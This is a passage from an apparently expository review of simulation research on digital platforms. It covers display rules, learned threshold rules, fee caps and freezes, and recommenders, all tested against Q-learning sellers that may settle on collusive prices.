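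The poor result for price-directed prominence with μ = 0.25 also depends on how patient the sellers are. When they valued the next round's profit at 85 percent of this round's instead of 95 percent, the rule raised surplus as long as at least 73 percent of customers saw only one seller. The dynamic version could raise surplus at every level of patience that Johnson and colleagues tried except the highest, 99 percent. That exception matters because sellers whose software changes prices every few minutes have little reason to discount the next round's profit. In theory, the dynamic rule should still work at that level, so the failure probably reflects the learning method more than the market. A platform whose merchants reprice that often would still want to see the rule succeed with very patient sellers before relying on it.

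### Whether a platform would want such a rule

A rule that helps customers may cost the platform money. In these simulations, sellers' prices were already below the level that maximises revenue, so both rules reduced the revenue from each customer. A platform that takes a percentage of sales would lose money unless better prices attracted enough new customers. Under the dynamic rule with μ = 0.25 and 70 percent of customers seeing one seller, each 1 percent of extra surplus would have to bring in 2 percent more customers for revenue to break even. With μ = 0.05, it would have to bring in 0.3 percent more. If the platform instead charges a fixed fee per unit, its income depends on the number of units sold, and the break-even figures fall to 0.27 and 0.05 percent.

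These figures assume that fees stay the same. In the supplement, Johnson and colleagues let the platform choose a new fee along with the rule. If the sellers compete and the fee is per unit, price-directed prominence still benefits both the platform and customers, as long as more than 37 percent of sellers remain on display. If the platform takes a share of revenue instead, customers do not always gain.

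Johnson and colleagues warn that if display depended entirely on price, real sellers might respond with cheap goods of poor quality. Their experiments cannot show this because the simulated sellers cannot change their products, whose quality is fixed at a = 2.

### A platform that learns its own rule

Brero and colleagues had the platform search for a rule instead of writing one by hand. They limited the search to threshold rules, which display every seller whose price is at or below a ceiling. The ceiling either stays the same in every round or depends on the prices the sellers have just posted. Unlike the two rules above, a threshold rule can keep both products on display.

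In theory, the platform needs only a simple threshold rule with a fixed price ceiling just above unit cost. Every seller then has to price under the ceiling to sell anything, and customers still see every product. Brero and colleagues prove that this rule brings surplus as close as desired to its maximum when the sellers play the equilibrium of the resulting game. However, the platform has to know the unit cost or find a suitable ceiling by trial and error.

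Their platform learns through repeated trials, each with two phases:

1. In the adaptation phase, two Q-learning sellers set prices for 50,000 rounds while the platform applies its current rule. The platform receives no reward.

2. In the measurement phase, the sellers stop updating their tables. The platform applies the same rule for 30 rounds and receives the consumer surplus in each round as its reward.

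The platform then adjusts its rule with an actor-critic method, and the sellers return to full exploration for the next trial. Training lasted 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 trials, and took 18 hours on one processor core. To limit the training time, Brero and colleagues gave the sellers only five prices to choose from, ranging from 0.95 to 2.10.

Separating the phases made a large difference. When the platform and the sellers learned at the same time and the platform received a reward in every round, its rules did no better than dynamic price-directed prominence. With separate phases, the sellers ended up charging the lowest profitable price, and both products were displayed. Averaged over ten runs, surplus was close to its maximum of slightly more than 0.94.

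That maximum depends on the price grid. The lowest of the five prices above unit cost is about 1.24, and two sellers who both charge it produce a surplus of 0.94. If they could charge exactly their cost, surplus would be 1.18. The coarse grid also makes the platform's task easier. With any ceiling between 1.24 and 1.52, each seller has only one price that earns a profit, so sellers cannot gain by colluding. With a finer grid, the platform would have to find a ceiling that leaves sellers a small profit but little room to raise prices together.

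The price grid may also explain why two studies disagree about price-directed prominence. Brero and colleagues found that it raised surplus in a market with μ = 0.25, whereas Johnson and colleagues found that it lowered surplus by 7 percent. Both used the same unit cost, product quality, patience, learning rate and exploration schedule. The most obvious difference is that sellers could choose from five prices in one study and fifteen in the other.

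Brero and colleagues also trained the platform without access to the sellers' tables or exploration rates, which no real platform could see, and it learned equally good rules. They call this learning "in the wild", but a platform could not do it with real merchants because, if prices changed every 15 minutes, 50 million rounds would take more than 1,400 years. The platform would have to learn in a simulator and then transfer the finished rule to its real marketplace.

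### Sellers stopped early and unfamiliar costs

Exploration faded so slowly in these experiments that the sellers were still choosing a random price about 60 percent of the time at the end of the adaptation phase. Brero and colleagues then set exploration to zero for the measurement phase. They say this saves computing time and would be unnecessary with longer phases.

Each seller tried every option often enough during the adaptation phase, since it made about 39,000 random choices and its table has only 125 entries. But it learned which prices were profitable against a rival that mostly chose at random, while collusion requires a rival with predictable reactions. Sellers measured at this point may therefore be easier to keep competitive than sellers that have finished adapting. The comparison between the learned rules and the two hand-written display rules is also slightly uneven, because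 the results for the hand-written rules came from sellers whose strategies had settled. Measuring early probably matters little for a fixed ceiling that leaves only one profitable price, since sellers would find that price either way. Its effect is less certain for a ceiling that changes with the posted prices, because settled sellers might learn to exploit it together.

A more serious weakness is that a fixed ceiling can close the market when sellers' costs are higher than they were in training. Brero and colleagues trained the platform on sellers with a unit cost of 1.00, and it learned a rule that was almost perfect in training. They then tried its rules on sellers with costs of 1.38 and 1.67. No permitted price was both above those costs and below the learned ceiling, so the sellers could not make a profitable sale, customers bought nothing and consumer surplus was zero.

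Rules with a variable ceiling had a similar problem at first. During training, the sellers nearly always ended up at 1.24, so the platform lost nothing by hiding everyone who charged more. Brero and colleagues therefore changed the measurement phase. In each round, with a probability of 40 percent, they replaced the sellers' prices with random ones from the grid. If the platform hid both sellers when the random prices were high, it lost the surplus that customers would have gained by buying at those prices.

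After this training, the variable ceiling let more sellers through at high prices, so customers were able to buy even when costs rose. The rule still limited collusion at the original cost. The fixed ceiling produced no surplus at the new costs even after the same training, because no single ceiling is both low enough to limit collusion among sellers with a cost of 1.00 and high enough to admit sellers with a cost of 1.67.

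### When the platform cannot see costs

A platform that sees only prices cannot tell whether two sellers charging 1.55 have high costs or have low costs and are colluding. In October 2026, Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this uncertainty part of the training. Both sellers have a unit cost of either 1.00 or 1.50, with equal probability, which they know but the platform does not. They choose among 15 prices from 1.00 to 2.10. The platform's rule sets a ceiling for each pair of posted prices, and the platform's reward is the average surplus at the two costs.

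The comparison includes two simple rules. A fixed cap displays every seller at or below a constant price. A clipped-minimum rule sets the ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices, but never below one bound or above another. With bounds of 1.31 and 1.55, it works as follows:

- If both prices are at or below 1.31, customers see both products.
- If the prices differ and at least one is above 1.31, customers see only the cheaper product, provided that it costs no more than 1.55.
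- If both prices are the same and between 1.31 and 1.55, customers see both.
- If both prices are above 1.55, customers see neither.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues scored every possible fixed cap and every pair of bounds on a separate set of seller runs (validation runs) and kept the best of each. They then measured the chosen rules on fresh runs. Without the fresh runs, a rule that won by luck on the validation runs would look better than it was. The best cap was 1.55, and the best bounds were 1.31 and 1.55.

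| Consumer surplus on fresh runs | Cost 1.00 | Cost 1.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Clipped-minimum rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Best of 10,000 random rules | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 training runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 training runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4 percent on average, but they average less than the clipped-minimum rule, which has only two numbers to set. All of the gain over the cap comes from the low-cost case. At a cost of 1.50, the lowest permitted price above cost is 1.55, so customer surplus can't exceed 0.643 if sellers are to make a profit.

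The mean also combines two distinct groups of training runs. Five of the 25 runs produced rules that scored between 0.538 and 0.579, worse than the fixed cap, while the other twenty produced rules that scored between 0.646 and 0.755. A platform could avoid settling for an average rule by training several and keeping the one with the best validation score. The rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues picked this way scored 0.755 on fresh runs, 17 percent above the cap but less than 3 percent above the clipped-minimum rule. Somebody with a good idea and a systematic way of choosing two bounds could therefore have achieved most of the improvement.

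Random search did badly even though it used as many seller runs as one training run of the platform. It tried each of its 10,000 rules on only one seller run per cost, so the rule that scored best may have done so largely by luck. This was a single search, but it suggests that good display rules are rare enough for guided learning to help.

### Why the best learned rule worked

Under the learned rule with the best validation score, low-cost sellers always settled at a price of 1.31 and high-cost sellers at 1.55, with both products on display. A low-cost seller at 1.31 has no reason to change its price. If it cuts its price to 1.24, it sells more, but its profit drops from 0.152 to 0.133. If it raises its price, the platform hides it. A high-cost seller at 1.55 makes a loss if it cuts its price and is hidden if it raises it.

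Customers would prefer a price of 1.08, the lowest available above the cost of 1.00, but sellers would not keep charging it. If both charged 1.08, one of them could raise its price to 1.31, remain on display and increase its profit from 0.039 to 0.087. The rule does not hold sellers to the lowest price because it has to allow for sellers whose high costs the platform can't observe.

The same prices are stable under the clipped-minimum rule, and the two rules treat every pair of equal prices identically. The rules differ in 70 of the 210 cases in which one seller charges more than the other. Those cases affect what the sellers earn while exploring, but they no longer occur once the sellers have settled on equal prices. Under the learned rule, low-cost sellers reached 1.31 in all 25 fresh runs. Under the clipped-minimum rule, they reached it in 20 and settled at 1.47 or 1.55 in the other five.

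The learned rule's small lead therefore comes entirely from guiding Q-learners through their trial and error. The final prices alone give no reason to prefer it. The clipped-minimum rule relies on an incentive that any profit-seeking seller faces, so it may be the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know how its merchants set their prices.

### What the theorem guarantees

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies the two-phase method. The modeller first specifies exactly how sellers respond to a rule, including their learning method, its settings and how long they learn. The platform may use any rule based on what it observes in the market, but must apply it the same way in both phases. The rule with the highest expected reward in the two-phase problem is then the best one for the platform to commit to against sellers that respond as specified.

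The theorem takes the sellers' response as given, so it does not test whether the model of sellers is good. If the modeller stops the sellers after 50,000 rounds, the guarantee concerns the best rule for sellers stopped at that point.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the platform will find the best rule. It concerns the optimum of the two-phase problem, but the platform searches for that optimum with PPO, which can get stuck. Five training runs fell so far short of the optimum that they ended below the fixed cap.

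The platform has to learn from the adaptation phase, although it earns nothing there. For any given prices, customers are better off seeing both products, so a platform that learned only from the measurement phase would learn never to hide a seller. Hiding the more expensive seller helps earlier, while the sellers are still learning that high prices lose them customers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove that if the platform ignores this influence on the sellers, its updates can on average make the rule worse.

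### An order book as an alternative

All of these experiments use sellers with Q-tables. Banerjee's sellers used deep learning and also settled on high prices. To counter their collusion, Banerjee proposes an order book, a running list of offers like the one a stock exchange keeps, which normally fills the cheapest offer first. This gives a seller another reason to cut its price, because the cut wins orders directly, and the platform doesn't have to decide which sellers customers may see.

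Order books suit standardised goods best. If customers care which of two products they get, filling the cheapest offer first can give them the one they like less, and they lose some of the benefit of choice, as they do when a platform hides a seller. A fair comparison of the two approaches would therefore use the same customers and learning sellers for both, and measure consumer surplus as well as prices.

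## Testing fees, taxes and fee caps

The experiments with display rules hold the platform's fees fixed. To test a fee cap, a modeller needs a platform that can respond by raising its other charges or by changing how it matches buyers to sellers. Wang and colleagues built a model of this kind for a delivery-style platform during a shock such as a lockdown, when buying directly from a restaurant becomes difficult.

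Only the platform learns in this model. Buyers and sellers follow fixed formulas and prices never change, so the model cannot show whether restaurants would pass a fee on to customers, learn to collude or change what they sell.

### Two buyers and two sellers

Wang and colleagues start with an example small enough to solve by hand. Buyers' orders and sellers' products have positions on a line. An order is worth 2 to the buyer, minus the distance between what she wants and what the seller offers. Buying off the platform takes effort, which lowers that value by another 1. A seller earns 1 per order and has a fixed cost of m per period.

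Seller 1 is at −2 and Seller 2 is at 0. Buyer 1 places m orders at −2 + ε, right next to Seller 1, and m orders at −1 + ε, slightly closer to Seller 2 than to Seller 1. Buyer 2 places 2m orders at 1 + ε, on the far side of Seller 2. Buyer 1 has never heard of Seller 1, so she can order from it only through the platform.

Suppose m = 100 and ε = 0.1. Without a platform, the only orders worth placing are Buyer 1's 100 orders from nearby Seller 2, each of which gives her a gain of 2 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.1. Seller 2 just covers its fixed cost, and Seller 1 closes.

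Suppose a platform charges both buyers one subscription price and both sellers another, and always sends an order to the subscribed seller that suits the buyer best. If both sellers subscribed, Seller 1 would get 100 orders and just cover its fixed cost, so the platform could not charge sellers anything. It would collect 180 from each buyer, or 360 in total. If it instead charges sellers 300, Seller 1 closes, and Seller 2 gets all 400 orders and can just afford the fee. Buyer 1 gets worse matches, so the buyers' subscription has to fall to 110, but the platform's revenue rises to 520.

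If the platform can also choose the matching, it sends all of Buyer 1's orders to Seller 1 and all of Buyer 2's to Seller 2. Each seller has 100 left after its fixed cost, and the platform takes this as its fee. Total welfare in the table is the surplus of buyers and sellers plus the platform's revenue.

| | No platform | Best match for each order | Platform chooses the matching |
|---|---|---|---|
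| Buyer subscription | None | 110 | 180 |
| Seller subscription | None | 300 | 100 |
| Surviving sellers | Seller 2 | Seller 2 | Both |
| Buyer 1's surplus | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Buyer 2's surplus | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Platform revenue | 0 | 520 | 560 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 600 | 660 |
| Total welfare for any m and small ε | εm | 6m | (7 − 4ε)m |

Giving the platform more freedom saves a seller and raises total welfare, although Buyer 2 is worse off. This result depends on both sellers paying the same fee. If the platform could charge Seller 1 nothing and Seller 2 a fee of 200, it would also earn 560 while sending every order to the best seller, and total welfare would be 680. Diverting orders to Seller 1 makes the two sellers equally able to pay, which is useful only because the platform must charge them the same fee.

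### The full model

The full model has 10 buyers and 10 sellers and runs for 12 epochs of about a month each. Each buyer places 10 orders per epoch. Every buyer and seller has a location on a square whose axes are taste (such as type of cuisine) and price level. A seller's location therefore sets its price, and its production cost is 20 to 40 percent of that price.

Each order falls near the buyer's location and is worth exp(−2 × distance) to her, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.61 for a seller at a distance of 0.25. The model doesn't subtract the price from this value. Price matters only through the distance and the buyer's budget, so a meal below her usual price level is as poor a match as one equally far above it. As a result, total welfare rises when an order moves to a more expensive seller that matches equally well, because the seller earns more and the buyer's surplus stays the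 same.

Each buyer knows some of the sellers and can order from them directly, which takes effort. The effort required is 0.1 in the first three epochs, rises during the six-epoch shock and returns to 0.1 for the last three.

The platform charges buyers one subscription fee and sellers another, and it takes a referral fee, which is a percentage of the price of each order placed through it. Before each epoch, some buyers and sellers reconsider whether to subscribe. They work out what they would have gained in the previous epoch on and off the platform, given the new fees and assuming that nobody else changes. Non-subscribers get the figures they need from the platform, which always reports them honestly.

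Staying with the same choice brings a habit bonus equal to the logarithm of the number of epochs that choice has lasted. If both options are otherwise equally good, a subscriber stays with a probability of 75 percent after three epochs and 86 percent after six.

A seller that makes no surplus for two epochs in a row goes bankrupt and cannot return. Unlike the small example, the full model has no fixed costs, so a seller off the platform fails only if it sells nothing for two epochs in a row. A subscribed seller can fail even with plenty of orders if its profits don't cover the subscription.

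The platform learns through an actor-critic method over 30,000 simulated runs of 12 epochs each. It either learns its fees while sending each order to the best-matching seller, or learns its matching while the fees stay fixed. Wang and colleagues never let it learn both at once, so the combination that did best in the small example is untested in the full model.

### An unregulated platform

When the platform can set its own fees, it raises them during the shock. The platform still increases total welfare, because very few direct orders are worthwhile in a lockdown. But after the shock, welfare stays below its earlier level, and buyers and sellers together have less surplus than they would without a platform. The table shows how often sellers went bankrupt. Core sellers are near the centre of the market, niche sellers are far from the centre and have at most one buyer nearby, and cheap sellers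 are those whose prices are in the lowest quarter.

| Share of sellers that went bankrupt | No platform | Platform maximising revenue | Platform that also values users' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Core | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Niche | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cheap | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

The last column is an idealised benchmark, in which the platform gives its users' surplus 40 percent as much weight as its own revenue.

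The revenue-maximising platform hardly changes how many sellers go bankrupt, but it changes which ones do. Niche sellers benefit because the platform introduces them to buyers who didn't know them. Sellers with low prices suffer because their margins are too small to cover the fees. For example, if the seller subscription is 2.0, the referral fee is 10 percent and production costs 30 percent of the price, a seller charging 0.50 keeps 0.30 per order and covers its subscription with seven orders. A seller charging 0.20 keeps 0.12 per order and needs 17 orders, but with 100 orders and 10 sellers, sellers average at most 10 each.

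### Taxes and caps on some of the fees

Wang and colleagues tested a 20 percent tax on the platform's revenue from buyer subscriptions, seller subscriptions, referral fees, or all fees paid by sellers. None of these taxes prevented the bankruptcies or the loss of welfare after the shock. The platform raised the charges that the tax did not cover. A tax on referral fees led the platform to lower them and raise subscription fees during and after the shock, which left subscribed sellers better off and buyers worse off. A tax on seller subscriptions led the platform to raise its referral fee so much that sellers ended up with less than before. Taxes of 40 and 60 percent had similar effects.

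A tax on all of the platform's revenue would avoid this shifting, but it wouldn't help sellers either. The fees that maximise revenue also maximise the 80 percent left after a 20 percent tax, so the platform would have no reason to change them.

A 10 percent cap on referral fees, similar to those several US states introduced, had much the same result as the tax on those fees. The platform raised its subscription fees, and more buyers and sellers stayed away, especially before the shock.

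Replacing a percentage fee with a flat fee also shifts more of the burden to small sellers. Suppose a platform charges 30 percent, and a large seller has 20 orders and a small seller has 8, all priced at 0.50. The large seller pays 3.0 and the small seller pays 1.2. If the percentage were capped at 10, the platform could add 2.0 to each seller's subscription. The large seller would still pay 3.0, but the small seller's bill would double to 2.4.

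Capping all three charges worked better. Each subscription was capped at 2.0 and the referral fee at 10 percent. The platform charged the maximum for all three, except that it set the buyer subscription lower before the shock. More sellers survived, and welfare did not fall after the shock. Wang and colleagues call the effect on bankruptcies moderate and note that a regulator would have to know where to set the caps. A cap that is too high has no effect, and one that is too low could make the platform unprofitable. The model leaves out this second risk because its platform has no costs.

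### Freezing the fees but not the matching

A fee freeze holds a platform's charges at levels it has used before. In a market without a shock, the most profitable charges were 1.2 for buyers, 2.0 for sellers and a 10 percent referral fee. Wang and colleagues fixed the charges at these levels throughout the shock and let the platform learn how to match orders to sellers.

In each epoch, the platform chooses a minimum match quality and a way of picking among the sellers that meet it. If the best seller would be worth 0.80 to the buyer and the minimum is 70 percent of that, every seller worth at least 0.56 qualifies. The platform can then pick the qualifying seller that brings it the most revenue, or it can favour sellers that have earned little. To favour low earners, it gives priority to sellers that have not yet earned back their subscription fee and picks the one closest to doing so.

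The table compares learned matching with always sending the order to the best seller, at the same frozen fees. The surplus of buyers and sellers is total welfare minus platform revenue.

| | Best match | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 973 | 989 |
| Platform revenue | 242 | 261 |
| Surplus of buyers and sellers | 731 | 728 |
| Share of all sellers that went bankrupt | 0.44 | 0.34 |
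| Core sellers | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Niche sellers | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Cheap sellers | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Learned matching clearly helps sellers survive, but the platform receives the whole gain in welfare, leaving buyers and sellers as a group with about the same surplus as before. Cheap sellers still go bankrupt at a much higher rate than the 0.52 they faced without a platform, which is unsurprising when the frozen subscription requires some of them to sell 17 meals an epoch. Frozen fees with best-match recommendations lower the overall bankruptcy rate from 0.57 on the unregulated platform to 0.44, so the fee freeze accounts for slightly more of the improvement than the matching does.

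The freeze works because a platform that can no longer raise fees earns more mainly by keeping subscribers. One seller's subscription of 2.0 brings in as much as the referral fees on 40 orders at 0.50. Sending a few orders to a struggling seller is therefore profitable, even if those orders would have suited another seller better.

The shock also makes buyers more willing to accept poor matches. Suppose a buyer knows a seller at a distance of 0.25. Before the shock, the seller's meal is worth 0.61 to her and ordering it directly costs 0.10, so she ignores any recommendation worth less than 0.51. If the cost of ordering directly rises to 0.60, that threshold falls to 0.01, and she will accept almost anything the platform suggests. The learned matching is consistent with this explanation. The platform mostly favoured low-earning sellers before and during the shock, then raised the minimum match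 quality as the shock faded.

These results average 100 test runs from only two separately trained platforms, a small number given how much the display rules trained by Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied between training runs. The platform also doesn't anticipate the freeze. A real platform that expected one could raise its fees beforehand, and the regulator would then freeze them at the higher level. Wang and colleagues describe the freeze only as "holding promise" in the abstract of the 2023 conference version. Ma's 2026 thesis, *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, which includes the study, lists calibration to data from existing markets as the first thing such models need before they can guide real decisions.

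### If users have to learn what the platform is worth

Accurate information is an important part of the mechanism. A seller outside the platform knows exactly how many orders it would have received as a subscriber, so the platform has to deliver orders to get that seller to subscribe. If the platform could exaggerate this number, it could collect subscriptions from struggling sellers without diverting any orders to them, at least until they found out.

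*Modelling the Rise and Fall of Two-sided Markets* (Ghasemi and Kucharski, 2024) simulates 200 drivers and 2,000 travellers in Amsterdam who have to learn about a ride platform. They form opinions of it from their own experience, from one another and from marketing, which need not be true. An opinion lies between 0 and 1 and changes slowly near either end. A good experience that raises a neutral user's opinion from 0.50 to 0.73 would raise a disillusioned user's only from 0.05 to 0.13. A bad experience of the same strength would lower a loyal user's opinion only from 0.95 to 0.87.

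With sellers like these, a fee freeze could work less well. Loyal sellers would keep paying for a while after they stopped getting orders, so the platform would have less reason to support them. Sellers that had left in frustration would be slow to return, even if the platform started to favour them. A freeze at the start of a shock might then save more sellers than one imposed after the platform had raised its fees.

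### If there is a rival platform

In Wang and colleagues' model, a buyer who dislikes a recommendation can only order directly, which is costly during a lockdown. If a rival platform offered her a meal worth 0.80 for a similar subscription fee, the first platform would risk losing her subscription if it kept sending her meals worth 0.56. Competition could therefore remove the slack that the platform uses to support weaker sellers.

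*Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) simulates two competing ride platforms in Amsterdam over 2,000 days. Every day, travellers choose between the platforms and public transport, and drivers choose between the platforms and another job that pays €12 an hour. Both groups learn from experience. The platforms take a fixed commission of 20 percent but adjust their fares in turn every 50 days. The rule under test guarantees drivers a minimum hourly income, with the platforms making up any shortfall. Like a fee cap, this rule reduces the platform's income from each driver, though it regulates what sellers earn instead of what they pay.

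Ghasemi and colleagues ran each version with and without lockouts, which allow a platform to bar some drivers on certain days to avoid topping up their pay.

| Guaranteed income | Fare per km, no lockouts | Fare per km, with lockouts | Traveller's wait, no lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1.40 | Not applicable | 3.5 minutes |
| 20% below the outside wage | €1.20 | €1.20 | 4.4 minutes |
| Equal to the outside wage | €1.20 | €1.60 | 2.4 minutes |
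| 20% above the outside wage | €1.60 | €1.60 | 2.0 minutes |

The platforms shifted the cost of the rule despite competing with each other. They raised fares at the highest guarantee. At lower guarantees without lockouts, they cut fares, because low fares kept down the number of drivers and therefore the cost of topping up their pay. Lockouts increased the platforms' profits and the income of the drivers who could still work, but service for travellers got worse at every level of the guarantee. At all but the lowest level, there were also fewer drivers than without regulation. A test in which the platforms could only change their fares would not have shown this response.

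Rival platforms may also fail to compete. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), two platforms use Q-learning to set prices for buyers and sellers, and they reach collusive prices even though they give future profit very little weight. Such platforms could treat users much as a single platform does. The low weight on future profit is also a reason for caution about the result, because Calvano and colleagues' sellers largely stopped colluding when they were impatient. The platforms' high prices may therefore result more from the way they learn than from any threat of retaliation.

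### If sellers can change their products or prices

A platform has other ways to respond to a cap when it also sells its own products. Seo, Wang and Parkes (2026), in *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration*, model a platform that charges a percentage fee and copies a seller's successful products after a delay it announces in advance. A single seller, knowing both the fee and the delay, decides which products to develop. It follows a strategy that Seo and colleagues prove optimal, so it doesn't need to learn its strategy by trial and error.

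In a market with three fairly safe products and one risky one, the platform did best with a 40 percent fee and a four-period delay. When the fee was capped at 20 percent, it charged the maximum and shortened the delay to three periods.

| | No cap | Fee capped at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 40% | 20% |
| Periods before the platform copies a product | 4 | 3 |
| Value to the seller | 292 | 386 |
| Value to buyers | 3,285 | 3,447 |
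| Value to the platform | 2,633 | 2,555 |

The platform partly circumvented the cap, but the seller still gained 32 percent and buyers 5 percent, while the platform lost only 3 percent. A partial cap can therefore help sellers if the platform's remaining options are a poor substitute for the fee. In Wang and colleagues' model, the platform could easily replace the fee because it could raise its subscription prices almost freely.

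When sellers set their own prices, fees can also affect how hard they compete. Eisfeld (2025), in *Seller Collusion in Two-Sided Markets*, shows mathematically that a higher fee per unit can help sellers collude by making it less attractive to undercut one another. The platform can then take part of the sellers' extra profit through the fee, although it loses if high prices drive buyers away. A cap on per-unit fees might lower prices by more than the fee itself, because it can also make collusion harder. This benefit would not appear in a model with fixed prices.

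*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates sellers that use Q-learning to set prices and advertising bids. When customers' search costs were high, a higher commission rate could increase the platform's profit, even though its advertising revenue generally fell. A regulator who capped commissions in such a market would also have to monitor advertising charges.

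Price-setting sellers pose the greatest difficulty for the fee freeze, because the platform can still decide who gets the orders. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) studies a platform that learns which products to make prominent while sellers use pricing algorithms. Whether the platform prevents or encourages collusion depends on what its fee is based on. Its interests are closer to customers' if it is paid by the number of units sold, and closer to sellers' if it is paid a share of their profits. The frozen fees in Wang and colleagues' model include a percentage of the price, so the platform has an incentive to favour higher prices. When prices are fixed, it can at most steer buyers towards expensive sellers. If sellers could change their prices, it might reward them for charging more.

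Ma's thesis also contains a theoretical model in which prices depend on which buyers and sellers the platform connects. If each buyer values all the sellers' products equally, the connections that earn the platform the most revenue also maximise total welfare. If buyers prefer some products to others, the two goals can conflict. Ma gives an example with two buyers and two sellers in which the platform's most profitable choice achieves little more than half the possible welfare. Restaurants are closer to the second case, so a regulator could not assume that free matching would work as well as it did with fixed prices.

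A direct test would let sellers relearn their prices for every matching strategy that the platform tries under the freeze, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues do for display rules. This would take far more computing time than the original study, because ten sellers would have to relearn their prices repeatedly while the platform trained. A faster first test would use the matching strategy that the platform has already learned, let the sellers adapt their prices to it and check whether the gain in survival remains.

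## Testing recommendations, advertising and platform entry

A platform can affect what merchants earn without changing its fees, by choosing which products to recommend, how to sell advertising and whether to copy merchants' products. These choices also affect the platform's own income and which prices and products merchants learn to prefer.

### Recommendations and the reward for undercutting

Xu and colleagues simulate a travel site that has three hotels and shows each customer two of them in ranked order. The customer sees prices and basic features in the list, then decides whether to open a listing to find out how well the hotel suits her. Opening a listing takes effort, so she stops when opening another no longer seems worthwhile. The hotels use Q-learning to choose among ten prices from $50 to $259. Their reward is revenue, as if rooms cost nothing to provide.

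In the comparison run, the site picks the two hotels and their order at random. One recommender picks the list with the highest expected revenue, and another picks the list with the highest expected utility for the customer. Her utility is the value of her choice minus the effort of searching. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 3 million rounds each.

| | Revenue-maximising | Random | Utility-maximising |
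|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | $238 | $166 | $91 |
| Sellers' revenue compared with random display | +19% | 0 | −46% |
| Customers' utility | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The recommenders have this effect because they change what a seller gains by undercutting its rivals. Xu and colleagues also simulated a simpler version of the market with logit demand, where this is easiest to see. Product quality is 1, costs are zero and μ is 0.25. Suppose all three sellers charge 0.88 and one cuts its price to 0.70.

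| | Revenue-maximising | Random | Utility-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue at 0.88 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Its revenue after cutting to 0.70 | 0 | 0.261 | 0.392 |
| Average price the sellers learned | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

With random display, the seller that cuts its price gains customers whenever it appears, and its revenue rises by 17 percent. The same cut raises its revenue by 75 percent on the utility-maximising platform, which always shows the cheaper seller. The revenue-maximising platform hides that seller, because showing it with one rival would bring in total revenue of 0.631, while showing the two sellers that kept their prices at 0.88 brings in 0.672.

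Xu and colleagues describe the high prices as collusive, but the sellers don't need to punish one another to sustain them, because the platform makes undercutting unprofitable in the same round. A further experiment supports this reading. Hotels using a bandit algorithm, which stores no information about rivals, charged $234, $166 and $99 under the three kinds of display. Much longer exploration also made little difference. The finding therefore depends less on the learning method than most results about collusion between Q-learners do.

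It depends much more on assuming that customers choose only from the hotels on the list. A customer who already knows all three hotels can book the cheapest one whether or not the site recommends it. It also depends on what the recommender is compared with. *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition* (Calvano, 2026) compares recommendations with a market where customers search on their own, and finds that recommendations raise prices and concentration but also improve matches and save search effort. A utility-maximising recommender could lower prices compared with random display and still leave them higher than if customers searched for themselves.

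We can be less confident in the dollar figures than in the direction of the effect. Xu and colleagues estimated customers' preferences from Expedia searches in which the site had ranked hotels at random, so a hotel's position did not reflect its quality. But the sample has only about 90 bookings from 1,067 searches, and Expedia did not randomise prices. According to the estimates, customers prefer hotels with worse reviews and locations, which suggests the model has left out something important. If its estimate of price sensitivity is also wrong, the simulated prices will be wrong.

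### What the platform is paid for

A site that takes a percentage of each booking has a strong reason to prefer the revenue-maximising recommender. If it switched to the utility-maximising one, it would need 2.2 times as many customers to earn the same commission. A site paid a fixed amount per booking would want to maximise the number of bookings. With a recommender designed to do that, the hotels charged $110.

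Many platforms care about both revenue and customers. With a weight of 25 percent on revenue and 75 percent on customer utility, the average price was $143. With equal weights it was $215, most of the way to the price under pure revenue maximisation. However, the model measures revenue in hundreds of dollars and utility in its own units, and raising the price by $100 lowers a customer's utility by only about 0.35 units. If the platform adds the two figures without converting them to a common unit, equal weights count a dollar of revenue almost three times as heavily as a dollar saved by a customer.

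The number of recommendations also affects prices. The next table shows the results with the utility-maximising recommender. Here μ measures how much the hotels differ in ways other than price.

| | One hotel shown | Two shown | All three shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, μ = 0 | $64 | $88 | $94 |
| Utility, μ = 0 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Price, μ = 0.25 | $69 | $91 | $131 |
| Utility, μ = 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
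| Price, μ = 0.5 | $69 | $88 | $176 |
| Utility, μ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A hotel that raises its price risks being hidden if the site shows only two of the three hotels, but not if it shows them all. When hotels differ a lot, some customers will still choose the expensive one, so removing this risk harms customers more than the extra choice helps them. The display rules tested earlier involve the same trade-off. Here, hiding one of three sellers helps most when products differ, whereas Johnson and colleagues' simpler rule did better with close substitutes. One likely reason is that this recommender accounts for how well each hotel suits customers, while their rule uses only price.

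### Learning to bid less for advertising

Sellers on Amazon also compete for sponsored places in the search results. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* adds one such place to the two-seller logit market with μ = 0.25. Some customers look only at the sponsored product, and the rest compare both products. In each round, each seller chooses a price and a bid, the amount it offers to pay per click on its advertisement. Each sale takes two clicks. The higher bid usually wins, but the result also depends on a random factor that represents how relevant the platform considers each advertisement.

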